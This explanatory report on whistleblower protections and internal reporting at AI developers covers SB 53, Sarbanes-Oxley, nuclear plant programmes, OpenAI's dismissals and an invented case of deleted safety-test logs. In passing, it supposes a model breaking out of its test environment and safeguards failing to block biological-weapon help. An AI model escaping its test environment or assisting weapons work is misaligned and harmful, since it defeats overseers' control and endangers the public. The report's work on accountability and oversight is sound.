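| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside supplier | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but with no specified technical protection |
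| Deadlines | Aims to acknowledge misconduct reports in 2 business days and give an update within 30 days; none for safety concerns | None given | Acknowledgement in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | None |
| Board's role | Compliance may alert the audit committee or the safety committee | None given | Shares oversight with legal and HR | None given |

Meta is missing from the table because the survey published no answers from it. In January 2026, AIWI listed Meta among the companies that had not published a policy.

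Google DeepMind's answers describe the strongest commitments on deadlines, including a right to go to the board or a regulator if the company misses one. But outsiders can't check those answers against the company's internal policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it keeps its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees", a reason that would apply to almost any staff policy.

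In the later survey, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that their policies explicitly covered misleading communications to regulators, evaluators or the public. OpenAI selected the option for pressure to suppress safety concerns, but not the one for misleading communications. Its 2026 policy covers violations of law, which would include a statement that SB 53 forbids, but an employee who sees a misleading system card has to work out alone that it could be such a violation.

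The Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives these reports at Anthropic, is well placed to judge whether the company followed its framework, but for the same reason may already have approved the decision that the employee is questioning. Complaints about the officer go to the president, which helps only if the employee knows that the officer was involved. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other routes, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions, but neither is designed for accusing a colleague of hiding a result.

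AIWI judged that OpenAI's new policy significantly or partially addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. OpenAI had told AIWI that a revision was already under way, so the criticism may not have caused the changes. The new policy still did not explicitly promise SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports, or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to trust the channel can't know that. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, answered AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

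### Audit committees and lawyers under Sarbanes-Oxley

An older US law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, gives directors a much larger role. Congress passed it after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 requires a listed company's audit committee, a group of directors who oversee its accounts, to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. Committee members must be independent, so they can't, for example, take consulting fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, and a company that doesn't comply can lose its stock exchange listing.

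Under SB 53, managers can design and run the whole channel as long as they share its contents with the directors each quarter. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, the audit committee is responsible for the procedure itself, so it can ask why a complaint never reached it. But Sarbanes-Oxley sets no deadline for answering complaints, and section 301 would cover the deletion of safety logs only if it affected the accounts or the controls on them, perhaps because the company had concealed a large liability. Meta and Google's parent Alphabet must already have such procedures, and OpenAI and Anthropic would need them if they listed their shares.

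Under section 307 of the same act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires some lawyers to report violations up the chain of command. A lawyer who represents a company before the SEC and finds credible evidence of a material violation of securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty or a similar violation must tell the chief legal officer, or both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it and, unless satisfied that there is no violation, take reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately. If the lawyer gets no appropriate response within a reasonable time, they must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably thinks it would be futile to tell the officers first can go straight to a committee or the board.

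Under this rule, someone who receives an inadequate answer must report the matter higher up. An engineer at an AI developer might be allowed to do the same but is not required to, so colleagues may see going to the board as disloyal. Critics of compulsory reporting argue that people stop confiding in anyone who must report them. Lawyers raised that objection when the SEC proposed to make them withdraw publicly from representing clients who failed to respond, and the SEC never adopted the proposal. The objection is weaker for test results, because staff record them as part of their jobs whether or not they trust their colleagues.

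### Employee concerns programmes at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants separate ordinary fault reports from complaints that the reporting system isn't working. Each plant must have a corrective action programme, in which workers report anything from a leaking valve to a faulty procedure and managers must fix it. Many also have an employee concerns programme for workers who fear punishment or think managers have ignored them. Its staff work outside the reactor's chain of command. They take the concern in confidence, investigate it or pass it to someone who can, and tell the worker the result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encouraged such programmes in a 1996 policy statement but did not make them compulsory. The NRC also stations inspectors at the plants, so a worker who distrusts both programmes can go to a regulator on site.

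That year, the NRC intervened at Millstone, a nuclear plant in Connecticut where internal reporting had broken down. Workers had complained for years that managers dismissed safety concerns and punished the people who raised them. The NRC ordered the owner to write a comprehensive plan for handling concerns and to pay for an independent overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, to monitor how it carried out the plan. All three reactors were shut at the time, and the owner needed the NRC's approval to restart them. Two restarted, in 1998 and 1999.

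An AI developer could easily copy the separation by having staff enter each failed safety test in a tracker that lets them close entries but not delete them, and by sending complaints about missing entries to a different team. The financial pressure would be much harder to copy, because Millstone's owner was losing the income from three idle reactors until it satisfied the regulator, whereas a developer whose reporting channel fails can normally keep selling its models.

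### Whether internal channels work

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the largest study of internal reporting, covers ordinary US companies. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used more than a million reports by employees of listed companies, supplied by NAVEX, which sells reporting software that Anthropic also uses. In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, they wrote that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of a system was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less in total settlements over three years. For a company with 100 lawsuits and 50 million dollars in settlements, that would be about 7 fewer lawsuits and 10 million dollars less in settlements.

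These findings are correlations. The researchers could adjust for measurable differences between companies, such as size, but no one assigned heavy use of a hotline at random. Managers who encourage complaints may also run safer factories and keep better accounts, which could explain the result. All the companies had bought a system from the same supplier, so the study compares heavy use with light use rather than having a channel with having none. It is most useful as a warning against treating an absence of reports as good news.

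Its measure of success is also a poor fit for suppressed records, because lawsuits and fines usually require someone outside the company to learn what happened. A company that hid its failures perfectly would face few of either, so on this measure it would look much like a company with no failures to hide.

AIWI gives figures from SEC cases in which 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, while 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. Internal reporting may make retaliation more likely, since an employer can't punish a reporter it doesn't know about, but these figures don't show that it does. The two percentages describe different groups of people, and neither group includes employees whose managers fixed the problem without retaliating. AIWI also says it has evidence that many people at AI companies don't know, understand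 or trust their employers' policies, which would keep even a well-designed channel from getting much use.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed a warning about poor monitoring straight to executives. The executives had the power to act but put speed first, so a lack of awareness can't explain this case. OpenAI replied that it has internal channels for security reports, but didn't say what it did with this one.

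In its own policy, OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in the ordinary course of work and expects managers to pass issues promptly to the appropriate reporting pathway. The two employees therefore did not need to find a special channel, and an executive who gets an e-mail raising a safety concern should refer it to compliance even if the sender didn't.

A referral might still have achieved little. The compliance team may close a safety concern once it finds that the right people made the decision with enough information, and executives who understood the warning and chose speed could pass that test. This limited review is defensible, because compliance officers are badly placed to overrule engineers on how to monitor a model, and staff often disagree about risk in good faith. But it works better when executives didn't know about a risk than when they knew and decided badly. Poor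 monitoring also leaves fewer logs to find later, even if haste was the only motive.

Other staff had taken security warnings as far as the board. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story from November 2026, drew on five people familiar with concerns that began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. After meeting with leaders and directors, some employees believed that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. One source said that an executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. The employees were judging by what leaders told them and may not have known what the leaders did afterwards.

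One of their complaints was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Restricting that access would make theft harder, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice a missing test result. A company that tightens security should therefore make sure someone outside each project can still see its safety records.

### Two routes for the invented case

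Suppose that the 60 trials in the invented case tested whether the model would help make a biological weapon, and that the developer promised in its framework to keep the logs. The published report says the safeguards "performed as intended", although they failed 18 times. On Monday morning, a manager tells three engineers to remove the logs. The manager reports to the head of testing, who approved the published sentence and is neither an officer nor a director.

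In the version where reporting works, one of the engineers writes down the order, the location of the logs and their hash, and submits them through the anonymous website before lunch. The handler classifies the report as possible destruction of records, sees that the head of testing approved the sentence, and keeps the case away from everyone in that line of management. By evening, engineers from another department have copied the storage and suspended deletion. The legal hold goes to everyone who works on evaluations, so it doesn't single out the three people who heard the order. Because the model is already in use, an independent director is told about the 18 failures on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the engineer gets a message confirming that the logs are safe.

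The inquiry may find that the manager only wanted the logs kept in a restricted archive, since they contain working attacks. In that case, internal reporting would have let the company clear the manager within days and keep the evidence. The company would still have to compare the published sentence with the target it set before the trials, and correct the report if that sentence misled readers.

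In the defective version, the engineer sends the same report through a similar website, but the handler forwards it to the head of testing, who knows most about the trials. SB 53's exception for accused officers and directors doesn't cover someone of that rank. The handler classes the report as a disagreement about the wording of a safety document, so nobody issues a hold. On Tuesday the manager asks the three engineers which of them complained. On Friday the logs disappear, and the only remaining trace of them is the hash in the engineer's note. A month later the company tells the engineer that the matter is under review, and the next month that it has closed the matter after consulting the relevant experts. At the end of the quarter, the directors receive the engineer's report in an appendix, with a note that the head of testing found no cause for concern. The company has met the statute's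 deadlines for both the monthly updates and the quarterly report to directors.

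## Choosing where to report, and protection against retaliation

The engineer in the defective version of the invented case has used the company's channel without result. They can still go to a state official, a federal agency, the European Commission's AI Office, an outside evaluator or a journalist, and could have done so on the first Monday, because California doesn't make anyone report internally first. But the law protects employees only for telling certain people certain things. An engineer who takes the note and the hash to the Attorney General is in a very different legal position from one who takes them to a newspaper.

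### The four tests under SB 53

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish a disclosure, or to prevent one by policy or contract, if it passes four tests. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, they are:

1. The person disclosing is a covered employee.
2. That person has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a danger or violation of the kind in the third test.
3. The information concerns either a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a danger to the public that is specific, substantial and due to a catastrophic risk.
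4. The recipient is the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The engineer would probably pass the first three. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is part of assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer knew of the 18 failures, heard the order to remove the logs and read the published sentence. These facts give reasonable cause to suspect that the sentence was misleading, even if an investigator later finds an innocent explanation.

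For other staff, the first test depends on what counts as a critical safety incident, which SB 53 defines in two ways. Under the developer's duty to report incidents to the state, a theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In the chapter on whistleblowers, which FindLaw also reproduces, a theft that causes loss of property is enough. The whistleblower definition determines who is a covered employee, so it supports the Institute for Law & AI's argument that security engineers qualify. The objection that the theft must injure someone applies only to the developer's duty to report. A developer must also notify covered employees of their rights. If it does so through individual annual notices, anyone who receives one has evidence that the company considers them covered.

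A danger is much harder to establish than a violation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and that hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out may not count either, however large. An employee should therefore report the problem as a violation, such as an unreported incident or a broken promise in the safety framework, if they can honestly describe it that way.

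If a report describes a violation, California's general whistleblowing law also applies, and it isn't limited to covered employees. The report can go to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Unlike SB 53, the general law doesn't require that colleague to be a covered employee, which matters if the report goes to a compliance officer with no role in managing safety risks. The report can also go to the Office of Emergency Services, which isn't on SB 53's list.

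### Contractors

Summaries of California's SB 53 differ on whether it protects contractors because the bill changed. A February 2025 draft counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on assessing or managing the risk. One State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as protecting "employees and contractors", while another Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the later changes.

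As enacted, SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, because its definition of a covered employee mentions only employees and no longer includes the draft's broader meaning of that word. A state panel had recommended covering contractors and other third parties, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

Someone who works full-time for one developer under a long contract might persuade a court that they are legally an employee, whatever the contract calls them. But they would have to win that argument before the court considered whether the developer had retaliated, so some of the people who see failures first have the least protection.

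### Proof and remedies

An employee who passes all four tests must still show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though it need not have been the main one. The developer must then meet a considerably higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

Suppose the developer dismisses the engineer three weeks after the report and blames missed deadlines. The timing, and the manager's question about who had complained, would help the engineer at the first stage. The developer would then need evidence such as written warnings from before the report, or records of dismissing other people for similar delays. Reporting anonymously makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove, and the engineer would probably lose at the first stage if nobody involved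 in the dismissal knew who wrote the report.

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. California's burden of proof would make retaliation easier to prove, but only if her objections concerned a violation of law or a catastrophic danger, and many child-safety concerns involve neither.

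A covered employee can also ask for a temporary court order before trial, for instance to get their job back. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and must consider how the case might discourage other employees from speaking. The order stays in force while the developer appeals, but it doesn't prevent the developer from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

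The state's own penalty is a much weaker deterrent than the threat of a lawsuit, which can lead to damages and a court order. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A developer with yearly revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every eleven minutes.

### Protection in Europe

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Member states apply it through their own laws. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. SB 53 does not protect relatives, which the Institute for Law & AI considers a particular problem in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

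The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and can report to either the company or the authorities. If the employer then punishes the reporter, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects some disclosures to the press. They qualify if the authorities have failed to act in time or if the public faces imminent danger. They may also qualify if an official report is unlikely to succeed, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

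This protection is of little use to an engineer in San Francisco. The engineer could report anonymously through the AI Office's online tool, but a Californian court would probably not enforce European employment rules against a Californian employer. California's general law covers violations of local, state and federal law, so it would not protect a report that concerned only the AI Act.

### Comparing the recipients

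| Recipient | Legal protection for a Californian employee | Chance of action | Risk to the reporter and to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | SB 53 and the general law | High if the manager is honest and senior enough; very low if the manager ordered the withholding | The manager knows who reported; secrets stay inside |
| Internal channel | The same, if the recipient has authority to investigate | Can save evidence the same day; depends on who handles the report | The company may work out who wrote it; secrets stay inside |
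| California's Attorney General | SB 53 and the general law | Can sue over violations; has no clear mandate over lawful dangers | No guaranteed anonymity; the report is exempt from public-records requests |
| Federal agency | SB 53 and, for violations, the general law | Low for most AI risks; better if the developer misled investors | Depends on the agency's confidentiality rules |
| EU AI Office | Little; much stronger for people working in the EU | Can demand a developer's technical documents | Accepts anonymous reports |
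| Outside evaluator | None | Can judge technical evidence but can't compel the developer to act | Dismissal for breach of confidence; secrets leave the company |
| Press | None under SB 53 or the general law | Unpredictable, but sometimes very fast | Dismissal or a lawsuit; secrets may become public |

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General may share an employee's report with legislators, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish a yearly summary of such reports, without details that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

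The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people, including contractors, immunity from liability under trade secrets law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files to get the secret.

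The best reason to report internally first is that only the company can stop a deletion within hours. Colleagues may also know an innocent explanation, and instructions for attacking the model stay inside the company. An employee who later reports externally can show that the company knew of the problem and had time to fix it. In the version of the invented case where internal reporting works, it saved the logs before an outside authority could have begun an inquiry.

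Reporting directly to someone outside the company is better when the person who hid the record controls the evidence or the internal reporting channel, since an internal report would warn that person. It is also better when executives already knew about the problem, because telling them would add nothing.

The choice depends mainly on who would learn of the report before the evidence was safe. If an independent team can copy the files before any suspect hears of the report, reporting internally is usually faster and exposes fewer secrets. Otherwise, the employee should go to the Attorney General first, and can still tell the company once someone has secured the evidence. A contractor should see a lawyer before reporting to either.

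### OpenAI's 2024 non-disparagement agreements

A company can also silence people by contract as they leave. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from the agreements.

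In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

SB 53 would now forbid part of such an agreement. A frontier developer can't use a contract to prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, so it couldn't stop a departing researcher from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger. But Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, and SB 53 doesn't protect public warnings. A company could exempt official reports and still ask a former employee to tell no one else.

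An older federal rule, SEC Rule 21F-17, also applies to these contracts. It prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under the rule.

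An AI developer might break securities law by assuring investors that its safeguards work while hiding tests that show otherwise. An employee who suspects this is protected from retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 only after reporting to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Someone who reports only to a manager has no claim under that act, though other laws may help.

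### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company accused them of violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In their open letter, the three said they had acted within OpenAI's working norms, did not believe they had exceeded their mandates, and had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They also urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a "pretext" for abandoning partnerships with outside safety auditors. Wang wrote separately that OpenAI had pushed out others before them "under suspicious circumstances".

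*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by supporters of AI whistleblowers, gives more of their side. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Wang said that she accidentally opened an executive's e-mail that an IT error had left available to her, and that she reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

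All three probably pass the first test, since safety researchers are the clearest example of covered employees. On OpenAI's version of events, the information went to an outside evaluator, and SB 53 protects disclosures only to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee of the developer. It would not protect this disclosure even if the information was true and showed a catastrophic danger. The general law doesn't list evaluators either. If the researchers had also raised protected concerns with executives, and these contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them for the mishandling alone. Evidence that it had treated other staff the same way for similar conduct would help.

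Even if OpenAI had no good reason to dismiss the researchers, as they say, they would still have to identify a protected disclosure to show retaliation under SB 53. Their statements to directors and executives pass the fourth test because those people had authority over them. The statements would pass the third if the researchers said, for instance, that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework. A general argument that the company should keep its models' reasoning easy to monitor might not be specific enough.

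Balesni's account shows how narrow the protection is. He says OpenAI dismissed him for talking to outside safety organisations, which are not on the list even if his job required him to talk to them. Wang's prompt report of her own mistake would count in her favour in deciding whether she mishandled information. But it isn't a protected disclosure unless she also reported a danger or violation, perhaps one she had seen in the e-mail.

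Most of the evidence that could settle the dispute is inside OpenAI. It concerns what instructions the researchers had about outside contacts, what material they shared, what they told executives, and when the company began to consider dismissing them. OpenAI had not published further evidence for its accusation when Koch's article appeared.

The case also shows that giving outside evaluators more access can put staff at risk. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea. Evaluators who work inside a company depend on its staff to explain records, but staff have no statutory protection if the company later decides that they explained too much. Until that changes, staff should get written permission specifying what they may share and with whom.

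### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in the US Congress would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its protection would cover reports of security failures that might let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law involving AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger.

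Under the bill, the danger would have to be "substantial and specific" but would not have to be catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a disaster to happen before someone may speak. An engineer who predicted that a model might break out of its test environment could therefore have a claim without showing that it might kill more than 50 people. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill would protect employees who report to recipients including Congress, the Justice Department and their own boss. None of these is an outside evaluator, so the bill might not have protected the three researchers for what they allegedly shared.

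A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and damages. No employment contract or arbitration clause could waive these rights, as Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector* explains. An agreement like OpenAI's would therefore be unenforceable against a protected report, though it might still stop a former employee from criticising the company in public.

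Senator Chuck Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups have urged the committee responsible for the bill to support it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried and failed to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

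Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill the strongest current proposal, but they want Congress to add tools from other federal whistleblower laws because the bill doesn't address all the pressures on AI insiders. They also say the defence amendment extended protection to contractors, whereas The Legal 500 says the original bill did. Congress should state explicitly that contractors are covered in whatever text it passes, because they were dropped from SB 53.

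### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

Whistleblowers often seem to bring about some change. AIWI reviewed six named cases and found that all of them affected the company in some way. The cases involve Kokotajlo and his fellow signatories, Frances Haugen at Facebook, Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson at Google, Shane Jones at Microsoft and Lukasz Krupski at Tesla. Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles after Krupski's disclosures, and Microsoft, where Jones still works, changed its image generator after he complained about violent content.

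In four of the six cases, the whistleblowers started inside the company and went outside later. AIWI lists only external channels for Kokotajlo's group and Haugen, and theirs are the only two cases it credits with influencing legislation. They may have had that influence because they went straight to the public and officials, or because their concerns were about whole industries rather than one product.

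Six cases are too few to choose between these explanations. Even if AIWI had picked them at random, which it did not, six successes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 54 per cent. AIWI found more than 70 cases, and the six it has published with names are mostly famous. It also counts greater public scrutiny as an effect on the company, and almost any well-known case would bring that. An employee whose report led nowhere and who never became known could not appear in the list.

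Outcomes for the people involved were less encouraging in a larger study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), who examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Of the named employees who exposed these cases, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

### Cash awards

Reinstatement and damages at best restore what a whistleblower has lost, but a cash award can make reporting worth the risk. The SEC pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties of more than a million dollars. Under the False Claims Act, a person can sue on behalf of the federal government over fraud against it and keep a share of any money recovered. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers an award.

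Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often seek awards under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so awards may not explain the whole gap. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) provide better evidence, using US court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could gain. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests the additional claims were not mostly frivolous.

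When Britain's financial regulators reviewed the American programmes in 2014, however, they found no evidence that awards increased the number or quality of reports, and they worried that paying for information would undermine internal channels. The later study weakens the first objection. On the second, according to figures AIWI cites, three-quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first, so the prospect of an award evidently didn't stop them.

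Awards based on SB 53's penalties would still be small. At the SEC's rates, the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would lead to an award of between $100,000 and $300,000, a fraction of the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk. That penalty would not qualify for an award under the SEC's rules, which require penalties above $1 million. To make awards attractive to AI researchers, legislators would need to raise the penalties or pay awards from another source.

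## Investigating suppression and disciplining those responsible

An employee can report that a record is missing without knowing who removed it or why. The company has to find out both before it can fairly discipline anyone. Companies rarely publish their internal investigations, but Cruise (2024) filed one with California's utilities regulator. In it, the law firm Quinn Emanuel explained how it had investigated what Cruise told officials about its October 2023 robotaxi crash, and what the firm could not establish.

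### Who runs the investigation

Whoever commissions an investigation decides which questions it covers and usually sees the results first. Anyone who may have been involved in the suppression, including any lawyer who advised on the disputed document, should therefore have no part in choosing the investigator, setting the questions or reading drafts.

In-house lawyers can start within hours and know where the files are, so they are well placed to issue a legal hold and handle minor cases. But they may end up judging their own work. A Cruise paralegal asked two of the company's lawyers to approve a draft of the first written crash report, which left out the dragging. When staff later asked about the omission, one of the two lawyers drafted an answer for the other to check. The lawyer wrote that Cruise had shown the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the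 federal road safety agency, at a meeting that morning. On the day of the meeting, the same lawyer had told a colleague that the video cut out before the car started moving again. Cruise's chief legal officer did not use the answer.

An outside firm hired by management has more distance than internal investigators but still depends on the executives who pay it. In 2014 General Motors (GM), which later bought Cruise, investigated why it had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a deadly ignition-switch defect. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, and its board hired Anton Valukas, the chairman of a law firm that already worked for GM, according to Insurance Journal (2014). He found that Barra had known few details. He may well have been right, but the finding would have been more convincing from a firm with no ties to GM.

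When the evidence may lead to senior executives, independent directors should hire a firm that has not recently worked for the company and have it report only to them. The firm also needs permission to examine what information the directors themselves should have requested, because a finding that nobody had told them about the problem would suit them. GM's board, for example, reportedly hired a law firm to examine how the company shared information about defects, after directors had received no internal reports on the faulty ignition switches (Huddleston (2014), in *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

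Quinn Emanuel reported to the boards, but its clients were Cruise and GM jointly. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noticed that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's.

### Securing records and deleted files

Once engineers have copied the storage and suspended deletion, they can look for lost files in backups, e-mail attachments and earlier versions. The storage history may show who opened or erased a file, though not always in enough detail. Cruise could tell that more than 100 employees had opened the database entry on the crash, but not which photographs they had viewed. Its analysts examined the computer of the engineer who presented the video to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but could not tell which version he had played.

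An AI developer can sometimes replace a lost result by repeating the test. In the invented case, where safeguards failed in 18 of 60 trials, another team could run 600 new trials. If the failure rate was again 30 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would narrow to about 26 to 34 per cent. This works only if the developer still has the same model version, safeguards and prompts, so the legal hold should cover those as well as the logs. Repeating the test also can't show who knew the original result.

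### Interviewing witnesses

Investigators should read the documents before they interview anyone, then start with witnesses who have little at stake and finish with the suspects. They should interview each person separately and ask for an account of events before showing them any messages. A lawyer who conducts an interview must explain that they represent the company, not the employee. Before making a finding against someone, investigators should show that person the evidence and hear their response.

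A company should finish its interviews before it lays off witnesses. Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but Cruise laid off 24 per cent of its workforce while the inquiry was under way. The law firm learned only after the layoffs that two remote assistance workers had described the crash to a colleague in October. One had said that "you could see and hear the bumps", and the other had seen the car pulling over. One then declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) noted that the inquiry never established exactly what the remote team saw. Quinn Emanuel did not consider the missing interviews essential, which is reasonable for establishing what Cruise told regulators, but less so for establishing who knew about the dragging that night.

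### The standard of proof

Workplace investigators usually ask whether an allegation is more likely than not to be true. Quinn Emanuel applied this standard where recollections differed, giving particular weight to documents from the time. The standard is lower than the criminal one, but a finding of dishonesty can still end a career. That finding should rest on evidence that the person withheld the record, knew what it contained and meant to keep it from someone. An investigator who is 75 per cent sure of each of these, and treats them as independent, should be only about 42 per cent sure of all three (0.75³), which isn't enough for a finding of concealment.

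An allegation that is "not established" may still be true. If a suspect deliberately destroyed the best evidence, though, an investigator may reasonably infer that it was unfavourable.

### Who receives the report, and what to publish

The final report should go directly to the directors who commissioned it. Interviewees may check their own statements for accuracy, but the investigator should record every change. The company should then publish what the withheld record showed, who should have received it, how the inquiry worked, what the inquiry could not establish, and how many people faced discipline and at what level. It can leave out attack instructions and the names of junior staff.

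Cruise published nearly all of the report, with redactions in a technical appendix, partly because a judge had ordered the company to attach the report to a proposed settlement with the utilities regulator.

### Assigning responsibility

A storage history usually shows who deleted a record, but that may be the most junior person involved. If investigators stop there, the people who wanted the record gone stay in charge. Investigators also need to ask who ordered the deletion, who knew about it and could have corrected it, and who set targets that encouraged it. One person may have done several of these things.

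| Person | What the investigator has to show | Usual sanction | Grounds for a heavier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld the record | Knew what it was and had reason to think someone was owed it | Formal correction after following a plausible order; lost bonus after ignoring clear doubts | Dismissal for acting alone to deceive or lying to investigators |
| Ordered it | The wording, timing and purpose of the order | Lost bonus and dismissal if the purpose was concealment | Recovery of past pay; referral to prosecutors for misleading a regulator or destroying evidence |
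| Knew about it | When they learned of it, what power they had to correct it and what they did | Lost bonus or demotion | Dismissal for approving a statement they knew was false |
| Set the targets | How pay or deadlines rewarded silence, and what warnings they had | Lost bonus and new targets | Demotion or dismissal for ignoring earlier warnings |

Someone who sets targets may not know that a record is missing, so calling them dishonest would be unfair. They can still lose a bonus that depended on a launch the record might have delayed. Junior staff who knew about the missing record but could not correct it should not be disciplined if they told someone who could.

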